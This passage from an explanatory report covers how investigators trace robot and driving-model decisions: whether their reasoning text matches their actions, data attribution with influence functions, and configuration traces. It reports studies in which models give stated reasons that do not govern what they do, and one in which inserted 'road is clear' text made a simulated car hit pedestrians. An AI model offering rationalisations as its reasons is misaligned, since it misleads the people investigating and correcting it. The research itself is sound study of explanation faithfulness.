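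Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, showed the opposite pattern. Its text often disagreed with its speed, partly because the model kept producing instructions to brake after the car had slowed to a crawl. But the text did affect its driving. Inserting text about a stopped car shortened the path predicted for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, and inserting text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers inserted a message that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Without the message, it had always stopped for both. The same message had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

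These effects may be larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo learned from real footage, and Nguyen and colleagues think it relies more on text when the images look unfamiliar. Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real drives and found similar but smaller effects. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. ORION and another model, AutoVLA, needed some text, but its content mattered little. Changing the meaning moved their paths about 3 per cent as far on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved them about 16 per cent as far.

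Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car went to the side stated in its text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of recordings, and Alpamayo 1.5 in only 71 of 155. The measure is crude because it considers only the side on which the path ends. A car that moves left around a lorry and then returns to its lane could end on either side. But this limitation doesn't easily explain one example, in which the researchers erased a stopped truck from the images and Alpamayo's text changed from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed about the same.

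### One robot arm, two opposite results

Two research groups overwrote the text of the same robot arm policy, DeepThinkVLA, and came to different conclusions.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different texts. The arm succeeded in 86 per cent with its own text, 89 per cent with corrected text, 90 per cent with gibberish, 91 per cent with no text, and 91 per cent when the stated action was reversed, for example from "grasp" to "release". None of the differences from the arm's own text was statistically significant. The edits changed 19 to 27 per cent of the gripper commands, but not in any direction related to the new wording.

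In a larger set of episodes with the arm's own text, the gripper moved as announced after 9.0 per cent of the statements about grasping or releasing. It moved the opposite way after 14.9 per cent and hardly moved after the rest. Many of these last cases may be harmless, since the arm could write "pick up the pot" while still moving towards it. Such early statements don't explain why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after text about releasing something.

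In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction as well as the text. They used ten tasks that all start from the same scene, so the images alone don't determine what the arm should do. They made an instruction or text wrong by replacing the objects it named with others.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The arm's own | 97.3% |
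| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The arm's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Text generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the arm received a wrong instruction, the right text raised its success rate from 11.5 to 59.3 per cent, with gains on all ten tasks. The text must have influenced the arm, because nothing else named the right goal. But it did not control the arm completely. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the right text would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate, but success remained 38 points below that rate.

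The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the arm could still get the goal from the instruction when the text was wrong or missing. This is the same overdetermination as in the robot with a camera and a radar. Trinh and colleagues also paired wrong text with a correct instruction on three other groups of tasks, and success fell by only 3 to 6 points. A hundred episodes would probably be too few to detect an effect of that size.

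*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that deliberately wrong reasoning strongly influenced a vision-language-action model's decisions, and argues that this dependence can make stronger models perform worse. A result for one policy or kind of task may not hold for another, so an investigator has to test the policy version that was running, in the situation where it acted. The test is to change the robot's reasoning text and see whether its decision changes. If it doesn't, the next step is to repeat the test with other sources of the same information removed.

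### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving goes together with better reasoning by comparing two checkpoints (saved versions) of the Alpamayo driving model on 200 samples. One was trained only on demonstrations, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the one the human driver took.

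The version with reinforcement learning often had the better path even when its text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text had also improved, so the two were not completely unrelated. Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link inconclusive, because better driving with the same text does not prove that the car ignored the text. Training may have taught it to carry out "slow down for the cyclist" more skilfully.

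They then trained a critic, a separate model called Pinocchio, to judge five pairs:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the labels for this training. On 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent on examples that were not in its training data.

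The researchers used the critic's scores as part of the reward for a driving model. On about 20,000 German scenes, the model's overall consistency was 61.4 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for a model rewarded for reasoning like the expert text and 43.4 per cent for one rewarded only for an accurate path. The study reports these differences as gains of 4 and 18 per cent, but they are percentage points. The model's average path error was about 4 per cent larger than that of the model trained with the path-only reward.

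Gemini also did the scoring in this comparison. Since the critic had learned from Gemini's labels, the model had in effect been trained to get high scores from Gemini. Some of the gain may reflect the particular way Gemini scores, and human scorers would be a better check.

The study's other headline result comes from a test of rare events, in which the researchers used Gemini to paint hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. They report that their model responded 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo 1.5, but the scores were 7.6 and 4.6 per cent, or about five scenes against three, which is too small a difference to show much. The separate scores are more informative. Their model's path was a suitable response to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, or about 21, but the text also accounted for the response in only about five. In the other 16 or so, the car seems to have reacted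 through some process that the text did not describe.

Foutter and colleagues state that the critic measures consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A policy can pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. Their proof that consistency is necessary also assumes that a faithful policy describes the scene correctly and draws sensible conclusions. But a robot might misread a red light as green, write "the light is green, so I will cross", and cross for exactly that reason. A perfect critic would give this text a low score because it does not fit the scene, even though it faithfully explains the mistake and could be what an investigator needs after an accident.

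### Checking the action against the plan at run time

Developers can also keep a robot's movements consistent with its written text while it is working. In the method used by Wu, Li and colleagues, the robot writes its next step, and the policy then proposes several possible movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each. A separate vision-language model compares these outcomes with the text, and the robot carries out the movement that matches best. If the text is about soup, a movement predicted to end with the cream cheese in the gripper should not be chosen.

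On familiar tasks, the robot's text was always right, and most failures came from movements that did not follow it. The check improved success on these tasks by 8 per cent, and it performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods on tasks that combined known skills in new ways. A delivery robot at a kerb would need a simulator that could predict traffic quickly enough to be useful.

With this check, the plan helps to select the movement, so a different plan might have led the robot to choose another candidate. An investigator could confirm this from a log of the candidates and their scores. However, the check does not make the stated justification faithful. If the robot writes that it will wait because the light is red, the check compares the outcome with the plan to wait, but does not test whether the red light was the reason.

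Karnik and colleagues corrected the text instead of selecting the movement, using a second network to predict when a sentence was going wrong and steer its wording. In 300 difficult driving scenes, this reduced Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. For the robot arm, it raised the accuracy of statements about what the gripper was holding from 69 to 90 per cent. Task success stayed at about 78 per cent, however, so checking only the arm's text would have wrongly suggested that the arm performed much better.

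### Whether a plausible reason is good enough

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should offer reasons that merely sound right, known as rationalisations. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) rejects them and accepts only explanations that give insight into why the agent acted. He wants agents to record the alternatives they considered and why they preferred one, and to retrieve that record when someone asks. In his view, opaque policies learned from large amounts of data can't meet this standard.

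Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, also hold that an explanation must reflect the robot's actual decision-making, because people act on it. A robot that drops something may need a mechanic because its grip failed, or clearer communication because it wrongly believed that someone told it to let go. A rationalisation that gives the wrong cause leads people to fix the wrong thing.

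The case for plausible reasons is that someone walking beside a robot mainly wants to know what it will do next, and a short sentence may help with that even if it played no part in the decision. ORION offers some support. When the car was moving slowly, it sped up in about 96 per cent of the cases where its text called for speeding up, and slowed down in about 86 per cent of the cases where its text called for slowing down. A passenger could have used the text to predict what the car would do, although shuffling the words made no difference to the car. The online studies of CW-Net also offer some support, but neither result is conclusive, because nobody gave ORION's text to passengers and CW-Net's concepts do take part in the decision.

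Arnold and colleagues concede part of this, writing that predictability may matter more than explanation for some tasks that people and robots do together. They would not call the result an explanation. That distinction is sensible, but a forecast based on a rationalisation can fail as soon as conditions change, as happened with the traffic cone.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use robots that can offer only rationalisations. Langley's standard would exclude them, which would mean giving up whatever advantages learned policies have over transparent ones. The overwriting test allows a less drastic answer because it can show whether the stated reason affected a particular decision by a particular policy. It can't show how the network turned the sentence into a movement, or why it learned to respond to that sentence.

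## Tracing a decision back to its training

Suppose a counterfactual test has shown that the invented robot crossed because its signal reading was 0.55 and the road looked empty. The test doesn't explain why those two inputs were enough. With different weights, the robot would have waited, and training set the weights. A full answer therefore also has to explain what in the training made the policy respond this way.

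Tracing a decision back to particular training examples is hard because each recorded trip changes many weights slightly, later trips change the same weights again, and the policy may use nearly all of them for every decision. Whether the robot crosses on a blurred signal depends on the recordings of blurred signals and on thousands of other recordings that changed the same weights.

### Removing an example and retraining

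The ideal test is to remove one example from the training data, train the policy again from the start, and compare the two policies. Let f measure the behaviour in question, such as the score for crossing that night. Then

effect of removing example z = f(policy trained without z) − f(policy trained on all the data).

Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. With 300 demonstrations it takes 300 extra training runs, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as typically infeasible. The usual substitute is the influence function, a method from statistics that estimates what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight:

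influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here θ stands for all the trained weights, and the formula has three parts:

- **∇ℓ(z; θ)** measures how the policy's error on example z changes as each weight changes. Training pushes the weights in the opposite direction, to make the error smaller, which is why the formula starts with a minus sign.
- **H⁻¹** converts that push into a shift of the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. If the other examples hold a weight firmly in place, the same push moves it less.
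- **∇f(θ)** measures how the behaviour in question changes as each weight changes.

To estimate the effect of removing the example, the investigator multiplies the result by −1/n, where n is the number of examples.

A simplified version of the invented robot's training illustrates the calculation. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations, each with its own best-fitting value for the weight on the signal, and training sets the weight to the average of these values, 0.60. The weight on the road stays at 0.40. For one demonstration, the best-fitting value is 0.90. If the error is half the squared distance from that value, ∇ℓ is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 and H is 1. The signal reading was 0.55, so the score changes by 0.55 for each unit of the weight, and ∇f is 0.55. The influence is −0.55 × 1 × (−0.30) = 0.165, and removing the demonstration should lower the score by 0.165 ÷ 100 = 0.00165. Retraining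 without it lowers the score by 0.00167.

The estimate is very accurate, but the score is still about 0.728 and the robot still crosses, so no single demonstration like this one is a but-for cause of the crossing. If the data contained 16 of them, removing all 16 would lower the score to 0.699 and the robot would wait, but removing 15 would not be enough. Adding up the individual estimates gives 19 instead of 16, because each removal increases the influence of the remaining demonstrations.

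The standard derivation of the formula also assumes that training finds the single set of weights with the lowest error, which is unrealistic for a large network. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical justification that does not need this assumption, which may explain why the method often works anyway.

Influence scores also rank only the examples in the training set, which limits their use in investigating an accident. If a robot misreads a signal because its training included no lit billboards, no training example caused the error. An engineer must first suspect that billboards are the problem, and can then record some scenes with them and use the same formula, multiplied by +1/n, to estimate the effect of adding those scenes to the training set.

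### From one action to success at a task

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applied influence functions to robots that learn from demonstrations. If f is log π(a′ | s′), the log-probability of action a′ in situation s′, the formula estimates how much each recorded step of a demonstration made that action more or less likely. This estimate, called the action influence, does not depend on whether the action was good.

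To find out which demonstrations help the robot succeed, they need the influence on its success rate. They can't differentiate that directly, because it depends on physics that nobody has written down as a formula. Instead, they let the robot attempt the task several times and calculate, for each demonstration,

average over attempts of (R ÷ T) × (sum of action influences),

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and T is the number of steps in an attempt. The sum covers every pair of a step in the demonstration and a step in the attempt. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

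This calculation counts every action in a failed attempt against the demonstrations behind it, even if only one action was wrong. Over many attempts, this misplaced blame tends to cancel out. The researchers used 100 attempts in simulation and 25 on a real Franka FR3 robot arm. An investigator may have only one accident to study, with no other attempts to average over.

Two of the three tasks on the real arm come close to explaining why a robot behaved as it did. In one, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations the arm slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy slid the bin every time and never succeeded. New policies trained on data chosen using the scores succeeded in 84 to 88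 per cent of attempts.

In the other task, the arm had to take a book off a shelf, pulling it horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. The researchers had deliberately paired most horizontal pulls in the training data with a white background, so they could check whether the method found this association. At test time the background was always white, and the policy often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 attempts. The method ranked horizontal pulls in front of a white background as the top causes of failure, and success rose to 84 per cent after the researchers filtered the data. The explanation that the policy had learned to associate white with pulling horizontally is useful to an engineer.

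On the third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, the scores improved the success rate by 38 per cent on average. Results varied more across three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each. For lifting an object, about 15 per cent of the data was enough for the best performance, so most demonstrations could have been left out without harm. For a task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so a list of the examples responsible for its behaviour would have to include nearly the whole training set.

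### Choosing demonstrations as a set

Later work builds on these scores. *ATHENA* (2026) proposes influence functions for choosing data for robots that learn several tasks. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that two high-scoring demonstrations can teach the robot the same thing. It lists each demonstration's influence on every recorded attempt, then chooses demonstrations that support success and whose lists differ from the lists of those already chosen.

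They tested this on three tasks with a real robot, using 10 real demonstrations per task and a pool of 1,200 simulated ones. Each selection method chose 600 from the pool.

| Simulated data used in training | Average success, 40 trials per task |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen at random | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID's scores | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 85.8% |

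The large improvement comes from choosing by influence at all. The advantage over CUPID's ranking is less certain. That advantage averaged 2.1 percentage points in 18 comparisons between simulators, while the reported spreads in the two methods' results ranged from 1.3 to 5.8 points.

An investigator might find the lists more useful than the final selection, because they show which demonstrations made a particular attempt more likely. In the tests on the real robot, however, all the recorded attempts succeeded, so the lists could not show what had led to a failure.

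### Why good selection is weak evidence for an explanation

Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents this approach as a way to interpret policies by tracing successes and failures to influential demonstrations. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they measure success rates after the researchers changed a large part of the training data. They don't test whether removing the top-ranked demonstrations would have changed one particular action.

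Selecting data is also easier than explaining a decision. As Agia and colleagues point out, selection only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, not accurate estimates of how large their effects are. Explaining a borderline decision does require those estimates. In the example with 100 demonstrations, the question was whether the score would fall by 0.03.

Data chosen for a small policy also improved π₀, a much larger vision-language-action model. Choosing data this way can save computing time, but the result suggests that the scores partly measure how good a demonstration is for any policy, whereas an investigator wants to know what made this policy act.

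The accuracy of these estimates for robots is still largely unknown. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyses methods that follow an example's effect through the steps of training, and finds that their errors depend on both the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the length of training. Its experiments cover classifiers and language models, and it leaves open whether the results hold for reinforcement learning or diffusion models. CUPID's main experiments used diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

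### When the policy produces its own training data

Decisions are harder still to trace when a robot learns by reward, because each round of training changes the policy that collects the data for the next round. If an early near miss makes the robot more cautious, it will wait more and cross less, and its later data will reflect that. Removing the near miss from training would therefore change the later data as well as the weights.

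*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by analysing one round at a time, because the data are fixed within each round. It again uses log π(a | s) for the action being explained. For each recorded step, it compares the direction in which the step pushed the weights with the direction that makes the action more likely.

In a driving simulator, a car learned to slow down when it was close behind another. Early in training, the records that most influenced this behaviour were those in which slowing down had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, largely regardless of the situation. Later, the most influential records came mostly from similar situations, with a vehicle just ahead. Near the end of training, nearly all influence scores were close to zero and consisted mainly of noise. An investigator who has only the finished policy and its last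 round of data would therefore probably learn little, because the records that formed the behaviour came from earlier rounds. The investigator would need saved copies of both the data and the weights from those rounds.

The method can also find faults in how the training program evaluated the robot's experience. The most harmful records typically had a wrong advantage estimate, which is the program's estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average. In one simple game, some poor moves had received high estimates. If the same happened to a delivery robot, it would learn to favor poor actions even if its trips had been recorded accurately.

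Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow an example's effect across rounds. Let Δ be the difference that removing the example makes to the weights. After each update,

new Δ = A × (previous Δ) + B × (Δ at the start of the round).

The term with A carries the difference through the update. The term with B adds the effect of a slightly different policy collecting different data. In a simulated moon landing, some steps that stabilised the lander looked harmful within their own round but proved helpful over several rounds, so measuring an example's effect over a single round can get the sign wrong.

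They compared their scores with actual retraining on two simulated walking robots, over two consecutive rounds. They removed groups of examples, let the policy collect new data, and checked whether the scores had correctly ranked the effects of the removals. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
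| Within one round only | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Across rounds, without B | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Across rounds, with B | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A correlation of about 0.2 is too weak for an investigator to identify the experiences behind a decision, and a real training run has far more than two rounds. Yet when Liu and colleagues used the scores without B to filter training data, their robots needed 42.8 per cent fewer recorded attempts on average to match standard training. Scores can be good enough for selecting data even if they are poor predictors of the effects of removing it.

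The term with B made almost no difference here, but the researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows how badly it can fail by comparing two ways to calculate how the final policy would change if an example had less weight. The first keeps all later data the same, while the second lets the policy collect new data afterwards. Rege proves that the two answers can have opposite signs, even in a problem with only two rounds. An experience can look harmful when the later data are fixed, although it led the learner to collect better data.

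He also proves that knowing the effect on every possible fixed record is not generally enough to answer the question about new data. But when training steps are small and the policy keeps some chance of each action, the difference between the two answers becomes very small. This may be why B mattered so little to the walking robots.

### Telling the data from chance

Suppose an engineer suspects that 200 recordings of crossings at empty roads taught the invented robot to rely too much on an empty road. She removes those recordings and retrains the robot. The weights change from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.63 and 0.35, and the score for that night becomes 0.63 × 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.6965. This is below 0.70, so the robot waits.

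The apparent link between the recordings and the crossing may be due to chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Retraining on all the data with a new random seed might have shifted the weights just as far, in which case she can't credit the change to the missing recordings.

Chance affects influence scores too. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One example got a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later. They found that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when the order of the data changed. One of these was TRAK, which Agia and colleagues used for their robots. Although the experiment used digits rather than robot demonstrations, the result is a good reason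 to repeat an attribution with several random seeds.

Panda and colleagues suggest testing whether removing the data changes the result by more than training randomness alone would. The engineer could train 20 policies on all the data and 20 without the 200 recordings. If 7 policies in the first group wait and 9 in the second do, the difference could easily be chance. If 2 and 18 wait, the recordings clearly matter. Even then, she has shown only that the recordings made crossing more likely, because two policies trained on them still waited.

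Because the robot in the accident came from one particular training run, she might reasonably keep that run's seed and change only the data to find out what caused the decision. But removing 200 recordings also changes which examples the program processes together from then on, so removing almost anything could disturb the run. As a control, she should repeat the training several times, each time removing 200 unrelated recordings instead, and see whether the robot also waits.

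Removing data can also change how much the results vary between retrained networks, with little effect on the typical result. In a small prediction task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. For a robot, this could mean that without certain recordings, its decision at the crossing would have depended more on chance.

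Results also vary considerably in robot experiments. Liu and colleagues report a best average reward of 1,643 ± 409 on the simulated Ant with their filtering method. An overall score can also hide differences between policies, as comparing the engineer's two policies shows.

| | Weights 0.60 and 0.40 | Weights 0.63 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| That night | 0.73, crosses | 0.6965, waits |
| Empty road | Crosses at a signal reading of 0.50 or more | Crosses at about 0.56 or more |
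| Busy road | Never crosses | Never crosses |

The policies disagree only when the road is empty and the signal reading is between 0.50 and about 0.56. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test moments meet these conditions, and that the light was green in five of them and red in the other five. One policy crosses in all ten and the other waits, so each makes five mistakes. They act identically in the other 990 moments, so they are equally accurate. The company could have released either policy, but only one would have crossed that night.

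If chance selected the policy that crosses, no training example explains why the robot learned it instead of the other policy. An investigator can still report that the training data fitted both policies equally well. More recordings of doubtful signals at empty roads might have ruled one out.

### Robots that keep learning after deployment

Everything so far assumes that training ends before the robot is deployed. Some robots could keep learning from their trips, in which case the policy that made a decision may exist for only a day or an hour. If the robot trains on data from an accident, an investigator who examines it a week later would be testing a policy that has already learned from the collision, unless someone can restore the old weights.

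To trace the decision, the investigator would need the weights the robot started with, every later update in order, and the data and random seeds behind each one. With these, an engineer can repeat the updates without the data from one trip and see how the weights would have changed if all later trips had stayed the same. But a robot that had learned something different on Monday might have met different situations on Tuesday. The engineer could let it collect new data in a simulator, but could not repeat a week of real trips under the same conditions.

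Rege shows that logs can sometimes answer this question too. The learning procedure must be known, and what the robot has learned must affect its surroundings only through its actions. The engineer then weights each logged sequence of events by how likely the altered policy would have been to take the same actions, compared with the original policy. To calculate the weight, she divides the altered policy's probability of choosing each logged action by the original policy's, and multiplies the ratios together.

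This becomes unreliable over long periods. If the altered policy is just 1 per cent more likely to take each logged action, the product after 1,000 decisions is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a few sequences can dominate the result. The method also requires an estimate of how often different sequences occur, and one robot's log contains only the sequence that happened. A company with thousands of robots that learn in the same way, from the same starting weights, could estimate these frequencies better if it had kept all their logs.

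## Tracing the configuration choices that allowed the decision

Suppose an engineer retrains the hypothetical robot and finds that 200 recordings made it more likely to cross. People chose to train it on those recordings, set the threshold at 0.70 and allowed it out after dark. These are configuration choices, meaning settings or design options that people fixed before the decision. They are often easier to investigate than the network's weights, because the people who made them may have written down their reasons or still remember them.

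### Conditions that were there all along

Most configuration choices are enabling conditions, which means the decision could not have occurred without them, but they did not trigger it. The robot's threshold had also been 0.70 on earlier nights, including nights when the robot waited at red lights. The difference this time was a signal reading of 0.55 for a red light.

A counterfactual test does not distinguish the reading from the threshold, since changing either can make the robot wait. The difference lies in what had recently changed. If engineers had lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 that afternoon, and the robot had often read red lights as 0.55 before, most people would say the update set off the crossing. An investigator therefore needs to know when each setting took effect as well as what it was.

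Describing the condition exactly also matters. The robot needed a threshold no higher than 0.73 to cross, not one of exactly 0.70, since it would still have crossed at 0.72.

### Which choices to look for

The table sorts configuration choices by what people decided, with examples for a delivery robot.

| Kind of choice | Example | How to test an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A single camera reads the signals | Refit the robot or simulate another sensor |
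| Permitted actions | The robot can go or wait, but can't edge forward for a better view | Add the action and retrain |
| Reward and demonstrations | A collision costs 1,000 points | Retrain with several random seeds |
| Thresholds | Cross at a score of 0.70 or more | Replay with another number |
| Overrides | No rule stops the robot at a doubtful signal | Add the rule to the replay |
| Operating area | The junction is open to robots after dark | Usually none needed, as the robot would have been elsewhere |
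| Updates | The whole fleet received new weights | Replay with the old weights |

Choices about how components connect are easy to overlook because they belong to no single component. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes recording failures caused by these choices separately. One example is a policy whose output rate does not match the motor controller's. The self-driving car whose planner received no information about cyclists had this kind of fault.

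*Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Schmerl and colleagues, 2024) classifies configuration errors in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software that engineers assemble with configuration files. Earlier research covered wrong physical units, wrong reference frames and wrongly connected components, but the researchers knew from experience that there were other kinds of error. To make a fuller list, they used questions that developers had posted on a help site. This source probably favours errors that make a robot visibly misbehave, because a developer is less likely to ask for help with a threshold that is slightly too low if the robot works well on most days.

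Some of the most important choices are omissions. The invented robot has no minimum signal reading, and no configuration file records this.

### The procedure

The investigation produces a configuration trace, a record of which configuration choices allowed a decision, who made them, and whether a different choice would have blocked it. The process takes six steps.

1. **List the settings in force at the moment of the decision.** Use the logged software version, because someone may have edited the current files since. Add choices that are not in any file, such as the operating area and the number of people supervising.
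2. **Find out who set each one, when and why.** Include default values. Leaving a default in place is also a choice, even if nobody thought about it.
3. **Rerun the decision with each setting changed.** Change one at a time, and use values that someone could reasonably have chosen. A threshold of 1.1 would stop this robot from ever crossing, so it says nothing useful about that night.
4. **Test pairs of changes**, because two changes may block a decision that neither blocks by itself.
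5. **Estimate what each alternative would have cost.** Apply it to situations in which the robot decided correctly, and count how many of those decisions it would have spoiled.
6. **Write the trace**, including the settings that turned out not to matter.

Estimating the drawbacks of an alternative setting guards against hindsight. After an accident, someone can nearly always find a setting that would have prevented it. Whether it was unreasonable not to choose that setting depends largely on its other effects and on what people knew at the time.

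### A trace for the invented robot

That night, the signal reading was 0.55 and the road looked empty. The investigator reruns the decision with five alternatives.

| Change | Signal reading | Threshold | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 | crosses |
| Higher threshold | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 | crosses |
| Signal reading recalibrated | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.718 | crosses |
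| Both of these changes | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.718 | waits |
| Much higher threshold | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 | waits |
| Minimum signal reading of 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 | waits |

The robot's score was 0.03 above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.72 reduces this margin by 0.02, and recalibrating the signal reading reduces it by 0.012. Neither change alone alters the decision, but together they reduce the margin by 0.032, so the robot waits. An investigator who tried only these two changes, one at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither the threshold nor the calibration mattered.

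A plain yes or no to whether a higher threshold would have blocked the crossing can mislead, because the answer depends on how much higher. It is more informative to say that any threshold above 0.73, such as 0.75, would have blocked it.

To compare the drawbacks of each change, the investigator uses a log of 1,000 earlier crossings, invented for this example. Someone has checked the camera images and found that the light was green for 990 crossings and red for 10. The minimum signal reading of 0.8 would have stopped all 10 crossings on red, but also 60 on green. A threshold of 0.75 would have stopped 7 on red and 12 on green. The pair of smaller changes would have stopped 4 on red and 5 on green.

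If each stopped robot waits 90 seconds for the next green light, the minimum reading adds 90 minutes over 1,000 crossings, or about five seconds per crossing, which seems modest. The delay may be longer at a junction where low sun always keeps the reading for green below 0.8, because a robot could wait there all afternoon. Another gap in the log is that it contains only crossings the robot made, so it can't show what a lower threshold would have done.

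The finished trace might look like this, with invented reasons.

| Choice | Who made it, and why | What would have blocked the crossing | Correct crossings lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.70 | Navigation team, because robots waited too long at 0.75 in trials | Any threshold above 0.73 | 12 at 0.75 |
| Signal calibration | The camera supplier's default, which nobody reviewed | A reading below 0.50, or 0.53 with a threshold of 0.72 | 5 for the pair |
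| No minimum signal reading | Nobody considered one | Any minimum above 0.55 | 60 at 0.8 |
| Junction open after dark | Operations manager, to serve evening orders | Closing it at dusk | Every evening crossing there |

Settings that look careless may not have affected the decision. For the robot with a camera and a radar, requiring both sensors to agree would have been safer in general, but it would have changed nothing that night because both reported an empty road.

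### Too many settings to test

This procedure is manageable for a robot with a handful of settings. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) cites over 220 listed parameters for the ROS navigation software and 622 for ArduCopter, which flies drones. Even if each of the 220 had only one alternative value, there would be 24,090 pairs of changes to test, so an investigator needs a way to decide which settings to try first.

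CARE, short for Causal Robotics Debugging, ranks settings by how strongly they affect a robot's performance. One fault that motivated it was a robot stopping half a metre from its target. The robot moves at 0.5 metres per second but its sensor sends data only once per second, so its map of obstacles is always half a metre out of date. In another example, a robot gets stuck because the obstacles are too close together for it to keep the distance from them that engineers have set.

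The method has three phases.

A program builds a causal graph from the recorded results of many missions, which the robot performs under different settings. The graph has a layer of settings, a layer of measurements such as distance travelled, and a layer of outcomes such as energy use and mission success. The program starts by linking every variable to every other. It deletes links that make no sense, such as one setting causing another, and then links between variables that are statistically independent once it has taken other variables into account. It adds arrows to the remaining links where the data determine their direction. If a link could still run either way, the program estimates whether a fairly simple hidden cause could explain it. If not, it chooses the direction that requires less random noise to explain the data.

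The program finds causal paths by starting from an outcome and following the arrows backwards until it reaches variables with no causes of their own. One path might lead from a setting through distance travelled to energy use.

**Ranking the paths.** For each link from V₁ to V₂ on a path, the program calculates the average causal effect,

ACE(V₂, V₁) = (1/N) Σ (E[V₂ | do(V₁ = y)] − E[V₂ | do(V₁ = x)]).

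Here E[V₂ | do(V₁ = x)] is the expected value of V₂ if someone sets V₁ to x, rather than its average over missions where V₁ happened to be x. N is the number of permitted values of V₁, and the sum runs over pairs of them. It presumably counts each pair once, since the differences would cancel out if it included both orders. The score for a path is the average over its links, and settings on high-scoring paths are the main candidate causes.

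### When failures seem to help

Hossen and colleagues use a causal graph because simple correlations can be misleading. In one example from their data, missions were more likely to succeed when the robot's path planner had failed more often. But when they took into account the obstacle cost along the robot's path, more planner failures went with fewer successes. Obstacle cost was a confounder, a common cause of both planner failures and mission success.

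Suppose that on half of 200 missions, the planner heavily penalizes paths that pass near obstacles. On those missions, it often fails to find a path, but the paths it does find are safe.

| Missions | Many planner failures | Few planner failures |
|---|---|---|
| High obstacle cost | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
| Low obstacle cost | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
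| All | 68 of 100 succeed (68%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

In each of the first two rows, missions with more planner failures succeeded less often. The last row appears to show the opposite because most of the missions with many failures also had safe paths.

### How well CARE worked

The researchers trained the graph on 400 simulated missions by Husky, a four-wheeled robot. The robot had to reach five targets among obstacles and narrow passages it did not know about beforehand. To check the ranking, they varied two settings from each of three ranks, leaving the others at their defaults, and ran 50 trials per rank. If the ranking is right, changing the top-ranked settings should make the results vary most.

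| Variance over 50 trials | Rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, simulated Husky | 24.32 | 13.78 | 7.27 |
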